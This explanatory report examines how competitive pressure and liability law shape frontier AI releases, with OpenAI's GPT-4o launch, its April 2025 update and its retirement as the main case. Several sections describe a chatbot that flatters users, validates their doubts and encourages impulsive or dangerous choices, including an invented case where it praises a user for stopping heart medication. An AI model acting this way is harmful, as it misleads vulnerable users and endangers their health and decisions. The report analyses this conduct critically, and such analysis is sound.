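# Commercial pressure to release AI models and legal liability for harm to users

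## What a release decision involves and when a developer can be sued

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They earn money from a model mainly by releasing it, which means making it available to people outside the company. A release can be a new model, an update to an old one, or a single feature. Competitors, customers and investors give these companies reasons to release early. Liability law gives them a reason to wait, because they may have to pay when their products harm someone. Since 2024, families in the United States have brought a growing number of lawsuits over chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some of these families accuse the company of releasing its product too soon.

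### The steps of a release

Companies differ in their procedures and publish only part of them. OpenAI has described its own in some detail.

Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer trains it on a very large body of text and then, in a second phase called post-training, shapes how it responds to users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing a faulty ChatGPT update, describes this second phase. The model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Whoever decides how much each signal counts determines much of the chatbot's behavior before the formal review starts.

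Staff then test the candidate model's capabilities and safety. In automated tests, the model answers large sets of questions in mathematics, coding or conversation, and a program scores the answers. Experienced employees also talk to the model, which OpenAI staff call "vibe checks". A test has the most influence when failing it blocks the launch. In spring 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also tested answers about suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to block launches, and it had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when they are wrong or agreeing is harmful.

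The most capable models go through a separate procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. They write the results into a Capabilities Report, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, the committee also needs a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the remaining risk. This is the most formal part of the release process, but it covers only severe harms, which OpenAI defined as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company noted that its other safety work covers smaller harms. The lawsuits by families concern harms far below that scale, such as a chatbot worsening one user's illness.

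Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully before release, overlaps with these tests. The *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting scheme run by the intergovernmental OECD, includes OpenAI's account of how it tested GPT-4o, which it launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. More than 100 outside testers had access for several months to snapshots of the model from different stages of training. Early access gives a developer time to fix the problems testers find, but users get a later version, and only a test near the end can show how that version behaves.

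Before the final decision on an update, OpenAI also tries it on a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people on the old version (an A/B test). After the company's lawyers review the update, the CEO or a delegate decides whether to release it. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

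Anthropic (2023) published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the CEO and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had dangerous capabilities. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These powers give the trust some control over the evidence about risk, but they don't let it decide whether to release a model.

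These arrangements change, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot easily follow. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the disagreement is about whether the team still exists, and nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also announced that month that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the division of authority the framework set out in 2025 may not last.

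Developers rarely release an approved model to all users with all its features at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For a major launch, the developer also publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests and known risks.

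Each update to a model is also a release. The faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025 had done well in automated tests and with the users who tried it, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway on April 24 and 25, saw by April 27 that something was wrong, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as grounds for blocking a release. Releasing early is less risky for an AI company because it can reverse a release in about a day, which a car maker cannot do, but the reversal does not help users who have already been harmed.

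### How a launch date squeezes the tests

Executives may set a launch date before a model is ready, because of a planned event or a rival's expected announcement. Suppose a company plans six weeks of testing before a June 1 launch, but training overruns by four weeks. If the company keeps the date, the testers have two weeks left. Long red-teaming exercises, tests of how conversations develop over many days, and other work that needs a nearly finished model suffer most. The team also loses time to act on what it finds. Retraining would delay the launch, so the team can only add a filter, hold back a feature or accept the risk.

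The companies' own documents contain some evidence that safety testing benefits from more time. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days past the three-month interval in its policy, and that the delay had produced better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. OpenAI argued in its April 2025 framework that more frequent releases call for automated tests that can keep pace, with slower "deep dives" by experts where the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* covered reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews, and the company's reply that automation allowed a good balance. Automation saves time, but automated tests measure only what someone has thought to measure, and the sycophantic update passed them that same month.

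OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with comparably dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer.

### What the lawyers examine

Before a launch, a company's lawyers typically compare what it plans to tell the public with what its tests show, because an unsupported promise can lead to a claim for deception. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy makes a similar comparison between OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and its later admission that it had not tested the April 2025 update for sycophancy. Lawyers check warnings, age limits, terms of use and the handling of personal data, and they look at earlier complaints, which can show what the company already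 knew. They also consider whether the product does something that the law reserves for licensed professionals. In a November 2025 suit against OpenAI, described in the law firm McGuireWoods' alert *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), parents claimed that ChatGPT in effect practiced psychotherapy without a license.

Newer laws on frontier models have added to this work. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and in it committed to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and to withholding a model if the remaining risk is too high. These are again large risks, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The prospect of a lawsuit gives developers more reason than these laws do to prevent harm to individual users.

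Outsiders rarely learn what a company's lawyers advised about a release. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice. This protection generally holds even in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The privilege does not extend to the underlying facts, so a plaintiff may obtain a test report that the company sent to its lawyers, but not the lawyers' memo about it. Anyone who wants to know how legal review affected a release usually has to infer it from the timing of a delay, a warning that appears after a lawsuit, or executives' statements. These inferences are often weak, since a delay could result from a failed safety test or from a lawyer's concerns.

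### What an injured user must prove

In an invented case, Maria has a heart condition and begins to doubt her medicine. Over several weeks, she tells a chatbot that she feels better without the medicine. Its replies praise her for listening to her body and never suggest calling her doctor. She stops taking the medicine, falls seriously ill and dies a month later. Her husband sues the developer. The rules vary between US states, but he generally has to show that each element of his claim is more likely true than not.

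Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The husband must prove that the developer owed Maria a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and that this failure caused her injury. Because the claim depends on the company's conduct, the history of the release is central evidence. It would help him to show that managers canceled a test to keep a launch date, or that nobody acted on a tester's message about flattering answers on medical questions.

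Under strict product liability, Maria's husband would not have to prove carelessness. He would have to prove that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective when the developer supplied it, and that the defect caused the injury during a use the developer could have foreseen. He would most likely allege a design defect, which is a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. McGuireWoods reported that the parents in the November 2025 suit relied on two common tests for this. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether the risks of the design outweighed its benefits, given that a safer alternative was feasible. As the safer alternative, he might propose a version that responds to talk of stopping a prescription by urging the user to call a doctor.

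That second test may be hard to apply to AI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that developers cannot explain precisely why a model produces certain words rather than others. If no line of code produced the harmful reply, it is less clear which part of the design a plaintiff should ask the developer to change. This difficulty probably does not defeat such claims, because developers choose the reward signals and the safety features. If an earlier version of the same chatbot flattered users less, the husband could offer that version as the safer alternative.

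Failure to warn is liability for not telling users of a danger that the maker knew or should have known about. The husband must prove that the developer expected, or should have expected, flattering answers on medical questions, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have changed what Maria did. The last point is often hard to prove. Maria might have ignored small print telling her to consult a doctor, and she can no longer testify. Plaintiffs can bring this claim under negligence or strict liability.

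A wrongful death claim lets close relatives recover for their own losses, such as lost income and companionship. Maria's husband must prove an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective design, and show that it caused her death and not only her illness. A related "survival" claim lets her estate recover for what she suffered before she died. Families usually plead many claims together, and the November 2025 suit contained nine.

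### How developers defend themselves

A developer can argue that the chatbot did not cause the injury, for instance because Maria had already decided to stop her medicine. It can argue that she misused the chatbot in a way that the terms of use forbade and the company could not reasonably have foreseen. It can argue that the chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It can argue that a chatbot is a service and not a product, which would defeat a strict product liability claim but not a negligence claim. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. The developer can also invoke Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what others post, although a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. Courts have only begun to rule on these arguments. In an early decision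 in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features.

### Allegations, rulings and findings

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains allegations. Lawyers write it to persuade, often before seeing any internal documents, and they may quote a conversation selectively. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases in which, National Law Review reported, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. Coordination lets courts manage similar cases together and does not indicate whether the allegation is true.

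A ruling on an early motion does not establish the facts either. When a company asks a court to dismiss a case at the start, the judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. If Maria's husband survived such a motion, he would still have to prove his case. A jury or judge would decide the facts later, after weighing the evidence from both sides. Many cases settle before then, usually without an admission of fault.

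How far to trust a company's stated reason for a release or delay depends partly on whose interest that reason serves. OpenAI's admission that it launched an update despite its testers' doubts is easier to believe because it was embarrassing and legally risky. A company risks much less by saying it delayed a feature to protect users. That explanation deserves more weight when dated test results, internal messages or sworn testimony support it.

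## GPT-4o, from its early launch to its retirement

The lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market center on GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and withdrew a faulty update to it in April 2025. The company replaced the model that August, restored it about a day later, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The evidence on these decisions is uneven. Employees described the launch to reporters, and OpenAI published a long account of the faulty update, but it explained the retirement only briefly.

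### The launch in May 2024

GPT-4o works with speech and images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code and ran much faster. It also cost developers half as much to use through the API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a live webcast on May 13, 2024, a day before Google planned to announce new AI products at its annual developer conference.

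People who spoke anonymously to Fortune magazine said OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from a model with similar abilities that it expected Google to preview (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*). The safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. One source said they pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches for safety teams, over the objections of commercial staff, but this time she told the teams the date could not change.

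The Washington Post had already reported on the tests in July 2024. Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet a deadline set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers completed the work in one week despite complaints from employees.

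The two reports give slightly different lengths for the testing, perhaps because their sources counted different work. The Post's sources were describing tests under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for catastrophic risks, which the company was applying to a major model for the first time. OpenAI squeezed those tests into about a week, but other safety work had started much earlier. According to the system card, outside red teamers began testing early versions in March 2024, about two months before the launch, and continued until late June. They concentrated on the voice features, which OpenAI held back in May and released later.

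A member of the team that ran this check defended it to the Post, also anonymously. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team also held practice runs, booked human evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

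The fallback plan makes the early party invitation look less reckless, since OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. The plan also supports the employees' account of the deadline, because bad results could have changed which version users received on May 13, but the plan did not provide for a later launch. The defender of the tests agreed with their critics that the date left too little time, and he told the Post that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

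OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company would allow more time in future. OpenAI denied to Fortune that rivals affected its timing, saying that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

OpenAI and Fortune's sources also disagreed about GPT-4o's rating for persuasion. The rules at the time allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower in every risk category after safeguards. GPT-4o scored low on cybersecurity, biological threats and the ability to act autonomously, and just reached medium on persuasion. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4o's text changed people's political opinions more than articles by professional writers did. The AI text was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons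 but not overall. Kahn and colleagues reported that the safety team had made a preliminary judgment that the model was safe without entirely finishing or verifying the tests. They also reported that, after the launch, a researcher found persuasion might deserve a "high" rating, which would have barred the release. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw. Twelve weeks after the launch, on August 8, OpenAI published the system card, which contains only the medium rating and does not settle the disagreement.

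Two independent research groups, METR and Apollo Research, also tested GPT-4o for dangerous autonomous abilities, but only after the text version was public, so their findings could not have informed the decision to launch. Neither group found signs of a catastrophic danger that OpenAI had missed. Apollo, for example, thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its developers with catastrophic results.

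The employees' complaints about the short testing time have limited bearing on the harms in the lawsuits. The Preparedness tests covered hacking, weapons, political persuasion and autonomy, so another month of them would probably not have shown how the model responds to a distressed person over many weeks. OpenAI's wider testing was more relevant, because red teamers looked at self-harm content and at the risk that people would treat the model as human. OpenAI also saw some testers use language that suggested attachment, such as "This is our last day together." The company described these cases as apparently benign but said it needed to study how such attachments develop over longer periods. It had therefore described the risk of emotional reliance in print by August 2024.

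### The departures and the claims in court

Two leaders of OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems left within days of the launch. The company announced on May 14 that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had resigned. Jan Leike, who led the team with him, followed a few days later and wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's resignation is good evidence of a wider conflict over priorities, although he did not mention the GPT-4o tests in that statement. Sutskever's is weaker evidence because he had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had stayed away from the company since Altman's return.

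In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI and Altman (Arshad, 2025). They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers. That claim is stronger than the timing of Sutskever's departure can support. They also quote William Saunders, a research engineer who had noticed a pattern of rushed safety work. Saunders resigned in February 2024, so he was not describing the May tests firsthand.

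The complaint alleges more about the launch than the 2024 press reports did. The parents allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, that Altman moved the launch forward after learning of Google's date, and that OpenAI compressed "months" of planned safety evaluation into a week. Their most serious new allegation is that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming. The parents cite press reports for the short testing period, but they cite no document or witness for the claim that Altman overruled staff.

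In June 2026, lawyers for another bereaved family repeated that claim in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), again without giving a source. Florida's attorney general made it too, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Its repetition in three complaints adds little support for it, because lawyers routinely build on earlier filings. The later plaintiffs may have their own evidence, but they don't present it in these passages.

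According to Fortune, it was Murati who refused the safety teams more time. Fortune also reported that Altman pressed for a launch against internal objections, but the model was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. A source said that many of Murati's teams thought o1 was not ready and that Altman wanted it out quickly to impress investors. Altman may have set the date for GPT-4o too, with Murati enforcing it, in which case the two accounts would be compatible. The difference matters in court because the plaintiffs are suing Altman personally, and his own decision would tie him more closely to the alleged harm than a subordinate's would. Murati's sworn testimony, or the messages in which the safety teams asked for more time, could show who made the decision.

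Competition is the best explanation for the date of the launch. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's event, several sources told Fortune that Google was the reason, and Murati refused a kind of request that she had sometimes granted before. Nothing suggests that users were demanding a new model that week. Legal exposure does not seem to have slowed the company. The Raine suit was still 15 months away, and OpenAI's 2023 promises to the White House on testing were voluntary. If OpenAI's planning records showed that staff were working toward May 13 before anyone at the company knew of Google's plans, the date would look more like a coincidence. If the records showed that staff had been working toward a date in the summer or fall, the Raine family's version would become much stronger.

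### The April 2025 update

Over the following year OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o that changed its personality and helpfulness. One of them was the sycophantic update of April 2025. OpenAI later wrote that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

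In an invented example, a user asks whether to quit a secure job for a risky business. During training, the model produces a candid reply, which scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 3 on predicted user approval, and a flattering reply, which scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90 percent of the total and predicted approval for the rest, the candid reply wins by 7.5 to 5.4. If the main signal's share drops to 60 percent, the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.0, and training makes replies like it more common. A developer can therefore train a chatbot to flatter people without intending to, by giving their immediate approval too much weight.

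Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved in ordinary conversation:

| Evidence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, including on behavior | No test tracked sycophancy, and the behavior tests were too narrow to catch it |
| Comparison with the old version among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The measurements could not show in enough detail whether it was sycophantic |
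| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that something was slightly off | They were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few experts' impressions. It launched the update, citing users' positive response. This was weak evidence because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on user approval, so a flattering model would probably do well when users were asked which version they preferred. The experts' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on user approval or on tests OpenAI had designed in advance.

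OpenAI staff had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers were studying emotional reliance, a danger OpenAI had described in the system card nine months earlier, but this research was not yet part of the launch process. On April 15, nine days before the update, OpenAI had also announced that it would stop testing new models for persuasion before release (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low. The test probably would not have caught the problem, though, because it measured changes in political opinion, not whether a chatbot agrees too readily with its user.

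On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. This reduced the flattery without retraining, and the company then began to restore the previous version of the model. In its first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The software developer Willison (2025) found this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed on May 2, which he compared to a good report on a technical outage.

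In the longer account, OpenAI said that its new promise to block launches over a model's behavior would apply even when the metrics were good and the only evidence against an update was testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try an update before its release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. These promises address the specific mistake, but OpenAI did not say how strong testers' doubts must be to stop a launch or who would judge that. An executive who wants to launch could still decide that testers' vague unease is not enough to stop it.

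User demand, as OpenAI measured it, explains this release better than competition does. OpenAI mentions no rival's launch in either of its accounts, and an update it barely announced could not have drawn attention away from Google. Competition may still have mattered less directly, because people keep using and paying for a chatbot they enjoy. OpenAI presents the episode as a misreading of what users wanted, while several families allege that the company built GPT-4o to hold users' attention. The records of the user comparison could help decide between these views. They would support the families' view if the managers who approved the update discussed how often people came back or how long they stayed, and OpenAI's if the managers looked only at ratings of the answers. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on both sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT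 Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026), so investigators may see this evidence before the public does.

Fear of lawsuits probably did not drive the quick reversal, since the Raine family did not sue until four months later. OpenAI could also reverse the update easily because the previous version was ready to restore. The update does not explain every harm that families attribute to GPT-4o. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update was released, so his parents' case has to rest on earlier versions of the model and on a change they allege OpenAI had made to its written rules on self-harm.

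### Withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users objected. The company relented within 24 hours because of the number of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers.

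OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. Some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. What they valued was a milder form of the quality that had gone wrong in the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. The company had to weigh their wishes against its own recent conclusion that user approval can mislead.

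User demand is clearly the best explanation for GPT-4o's return, and the restriction to subscribers suggests that this demand mattered because of revenue. When a subscriber cancels, OpenAI loses income immediately and the subscriber may start paying a competitor, whereas a free user who leaves takes away only some future business. Figures on cancellations during those 24 hours would show how much this mattered. A sharp rise in cancellations would point to lost revenue and competition, while many complaints but few cancellations would suggest that OpenAI was responding mainly to its users' attachment to the model.

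Legal caution would have favored leaving GPT-4o switched off. The Raine suit was filed on August 26, less than three weeks after GPT-5's release, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for another five and a half months. Its legal position worsened during that time. More families sued over GPT-4o in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Anyone injured after the first suit could argue that OpenAI kept offering the model after a specific public warning about it.

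On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered what users had missed, including a choice of friendlier styles and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It added that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that retiring old models let it focus on the models most people use.

The 0.1 percent figure makes the group still using GPT-4o look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). If OpenAI calculated the share from a total of that size, some 800,000 people were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. If it counted only that day's users, the number was lower. Only paying subscribers could select older models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models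 From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so most users could not choose GPT-4o at all. If, for illustration, one user in 20 paid, 2 percent of subscribers would have been choosing it, which is still a small minority but 20 times the figure OpenAI published.

Some of these users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported three days before the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not give way. Three things had changed since August: fewer people used GPT-4o, its successors had friendlier settings, and OpenAI faced several lawsuits over the model. Because all three changed within the same six months, OpenAI's decision in February does not by itself show which mattered most.

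The details of GPT-4o's retirement point more to ordinary commercial reasons than to legal liability. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, although the lawsuits over the rushed launch do not center on those models. Less than four weeks later it retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it had just recommended as a replacement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company seems to have been retiring old models regularly. It also kept GPT-4o available through the API, so other companies could still build products on it. If OpenAI had considered the model an unacceptable legal risk, it would probably have ended API access too. However, the families' claims concern conversations in ChatGPT, and withdrawing the model there removed the most direct source of new claims.

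OpenAI had given GPT-5 users about three months' notice of that model's retirement. It gave GPT-4o users only 15 days, even though it knew how attached some of them were. OpenAI may have wanted to shorten the protests or end a legal risk quickly. But users of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also got 15 days' notice, which weakens any explanation specific to GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its announcement, but that omission is weak evidence of its motives. A company in litigation has good reason not to call a withdrawal a safety measure, because plaintiffs could present that as an admission. Usage figures for its other models would be more informative. If GPT-4o had far more users than the models OpenAI kept, low use could not explain its removal, and the lawsuits would become a more likely reason.

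## OpenAI's rush to answer Google in late 2025 and the money at stake

OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o to paying subscribers when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model went to the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two models' answers to the same question. On December 1, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, and ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Several families had already sued over GPT-4o by then, so OpenAI knew it might have to defend a hurried release in court.

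### What Altman ordered

Altman wrote in a memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and promised a new reasoning model for the following week (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, citing The Information's account of the memo). He said the model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. People who spoke to Bloomberg confirmed that he had asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). He also told staff to delay advertising and autonomous agents. The Wall Street Journal reported that side projects such as the video generator Sora were to stop for eight weeks (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*).

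Some of the postponed projects were meant to bring in money. OpenAI had been counting on advertising and an expanded shopping service to help it break even by 2030, according to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). Altman therefore gave up some early income to protect ChatGPT's popularity, which makes commercial sense because advertising income depends on keeping users.

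ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million weekly users against 650 million monthly users for Google's Gemini app. A monthly count is a looser measure because it includes people who open the app only once a month. But Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users since July, and visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November. OpenAI's position with business customers looked weaker. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of that market at 27 percent, against 40 percent for Anthropic. OpenAI disputed the figures and noted that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

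Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company had used code reds before to focus staff on one goal (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). It had also declared a milder "code orange" over sycophancy in spring 2025 and another in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

Google's history helps explain OpenAI's urgency. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months after ChatGPT's debut in 2022, but that its product still had many problems at the time. OpenAI launched first and took the lead. When Google released its AI products, some gave absurd answers, including advice to eat glue, and the company was mocked, but it had recovered by late 2025. Executives at a frontier lab could reasonably conclude that a late launch hurts a company more than an embarrassing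 one, although Google's case did not involve a death.

### A return to user feedback

One of Altman's instructions, to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", bears directly on the harms described in the lawsuits. He also wanted OpenAI at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. User signals include the choices people make when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side, which it does millions of times a day. Too much weight on user approval had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April.

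Schechner and colleagues reported that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user choices did little better on tests of science and reasoning, but people on LM Arena liked them far more than OpenAI expected. The company tracked the model's effect on daily use on internal dashboards and promoted the results to staff. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make a model unsafe.

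This reporting gives some support to the families' claim that OpenAI built GPT-4o to hold people's attention. It shows that the company measured the model's effect on daily use and valued that effect, but it doesn't show that the managers who approved the April update were looking at those numbers. The newsletter Platformer reported that correcting the sycophancy reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent much of the rest of 2025 trying to raise engagement again without making the model sycophantic.

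OpenAI answered that it balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing, and that it had changed its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. It also said that changes to GPT-5 had reduced the number of responses that broke its mental health rules by 65 percent. If those limits worked, Altman's instruction was not reckless in itself, but it did increase the company's legal risk. In April OpenAI could say that it had not foreseen the effect, but if a later model harmed someone by flattering them, a plaintiff could show that the company knew of the danger and had chosen to rely on the same kind of training again.

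### How quickly GPT-5.2 followed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the release up to December 9, The Verge reported (as cited in Sun, 2025). The model came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Executives had overruled some employees who asked for a later date, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal.

Those employees wanted more time to improve the model. The Journal does not mention safety testing, so the episode differs from the GPT-4o launch, when safety staff asked for more time. But it still shows that OpenAI's leaders prioritized the release date over some employees' judgment that the product was not ready.

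Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the launch but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). The company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months, and customers such as Box and Zoom had been trying it for several weeks, so some version of the model must have existed before Altman wrote his memo. Simo also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said the model was safer than its predecessors on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*).

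Most of this is compatible with the reporting, since a company can work on a model for many months and still release it two weeks early. The accounts conflict only over what determined the release date. The reporting is more convincing on that point, because Altman had promised the model for the following week in a memo about the threat from Google. But the change was probably small. If the original date was in December, OpenAI brought the launch forward by about three weeks at most.

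Fear of liability did not stop OpenAI from releasing its answer to Gemini. On the day of the launch, a new suit accused the company of contributing to a murder and suicide in Connecticut. Legal and public criticism may have influenced what OpenAI tested and chose to talk about, since Simo named the same harms that appear in the families' complaints. At the same briefing, OpenAI did postpone one risky feature, its planned "adult mode", until early 2026 because it was still working on how to identify teenagers.

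### Shorter testing in 2025

The dispute over GPT-5.2 followed an earlier one about testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, instead of the months they once had. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI defended the shorter reviews by pointing to its automated tests.

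Once testers have discovered a dangerous ability, engineers can write a test for it and run that test on every later model within hours. A company that has tested several generations of models should therefore need less time to check for the dangers it already knows. But the GPT-4 tester was describing abilities that nobody had seen before, and each new generation of models is likely to bring more of them.

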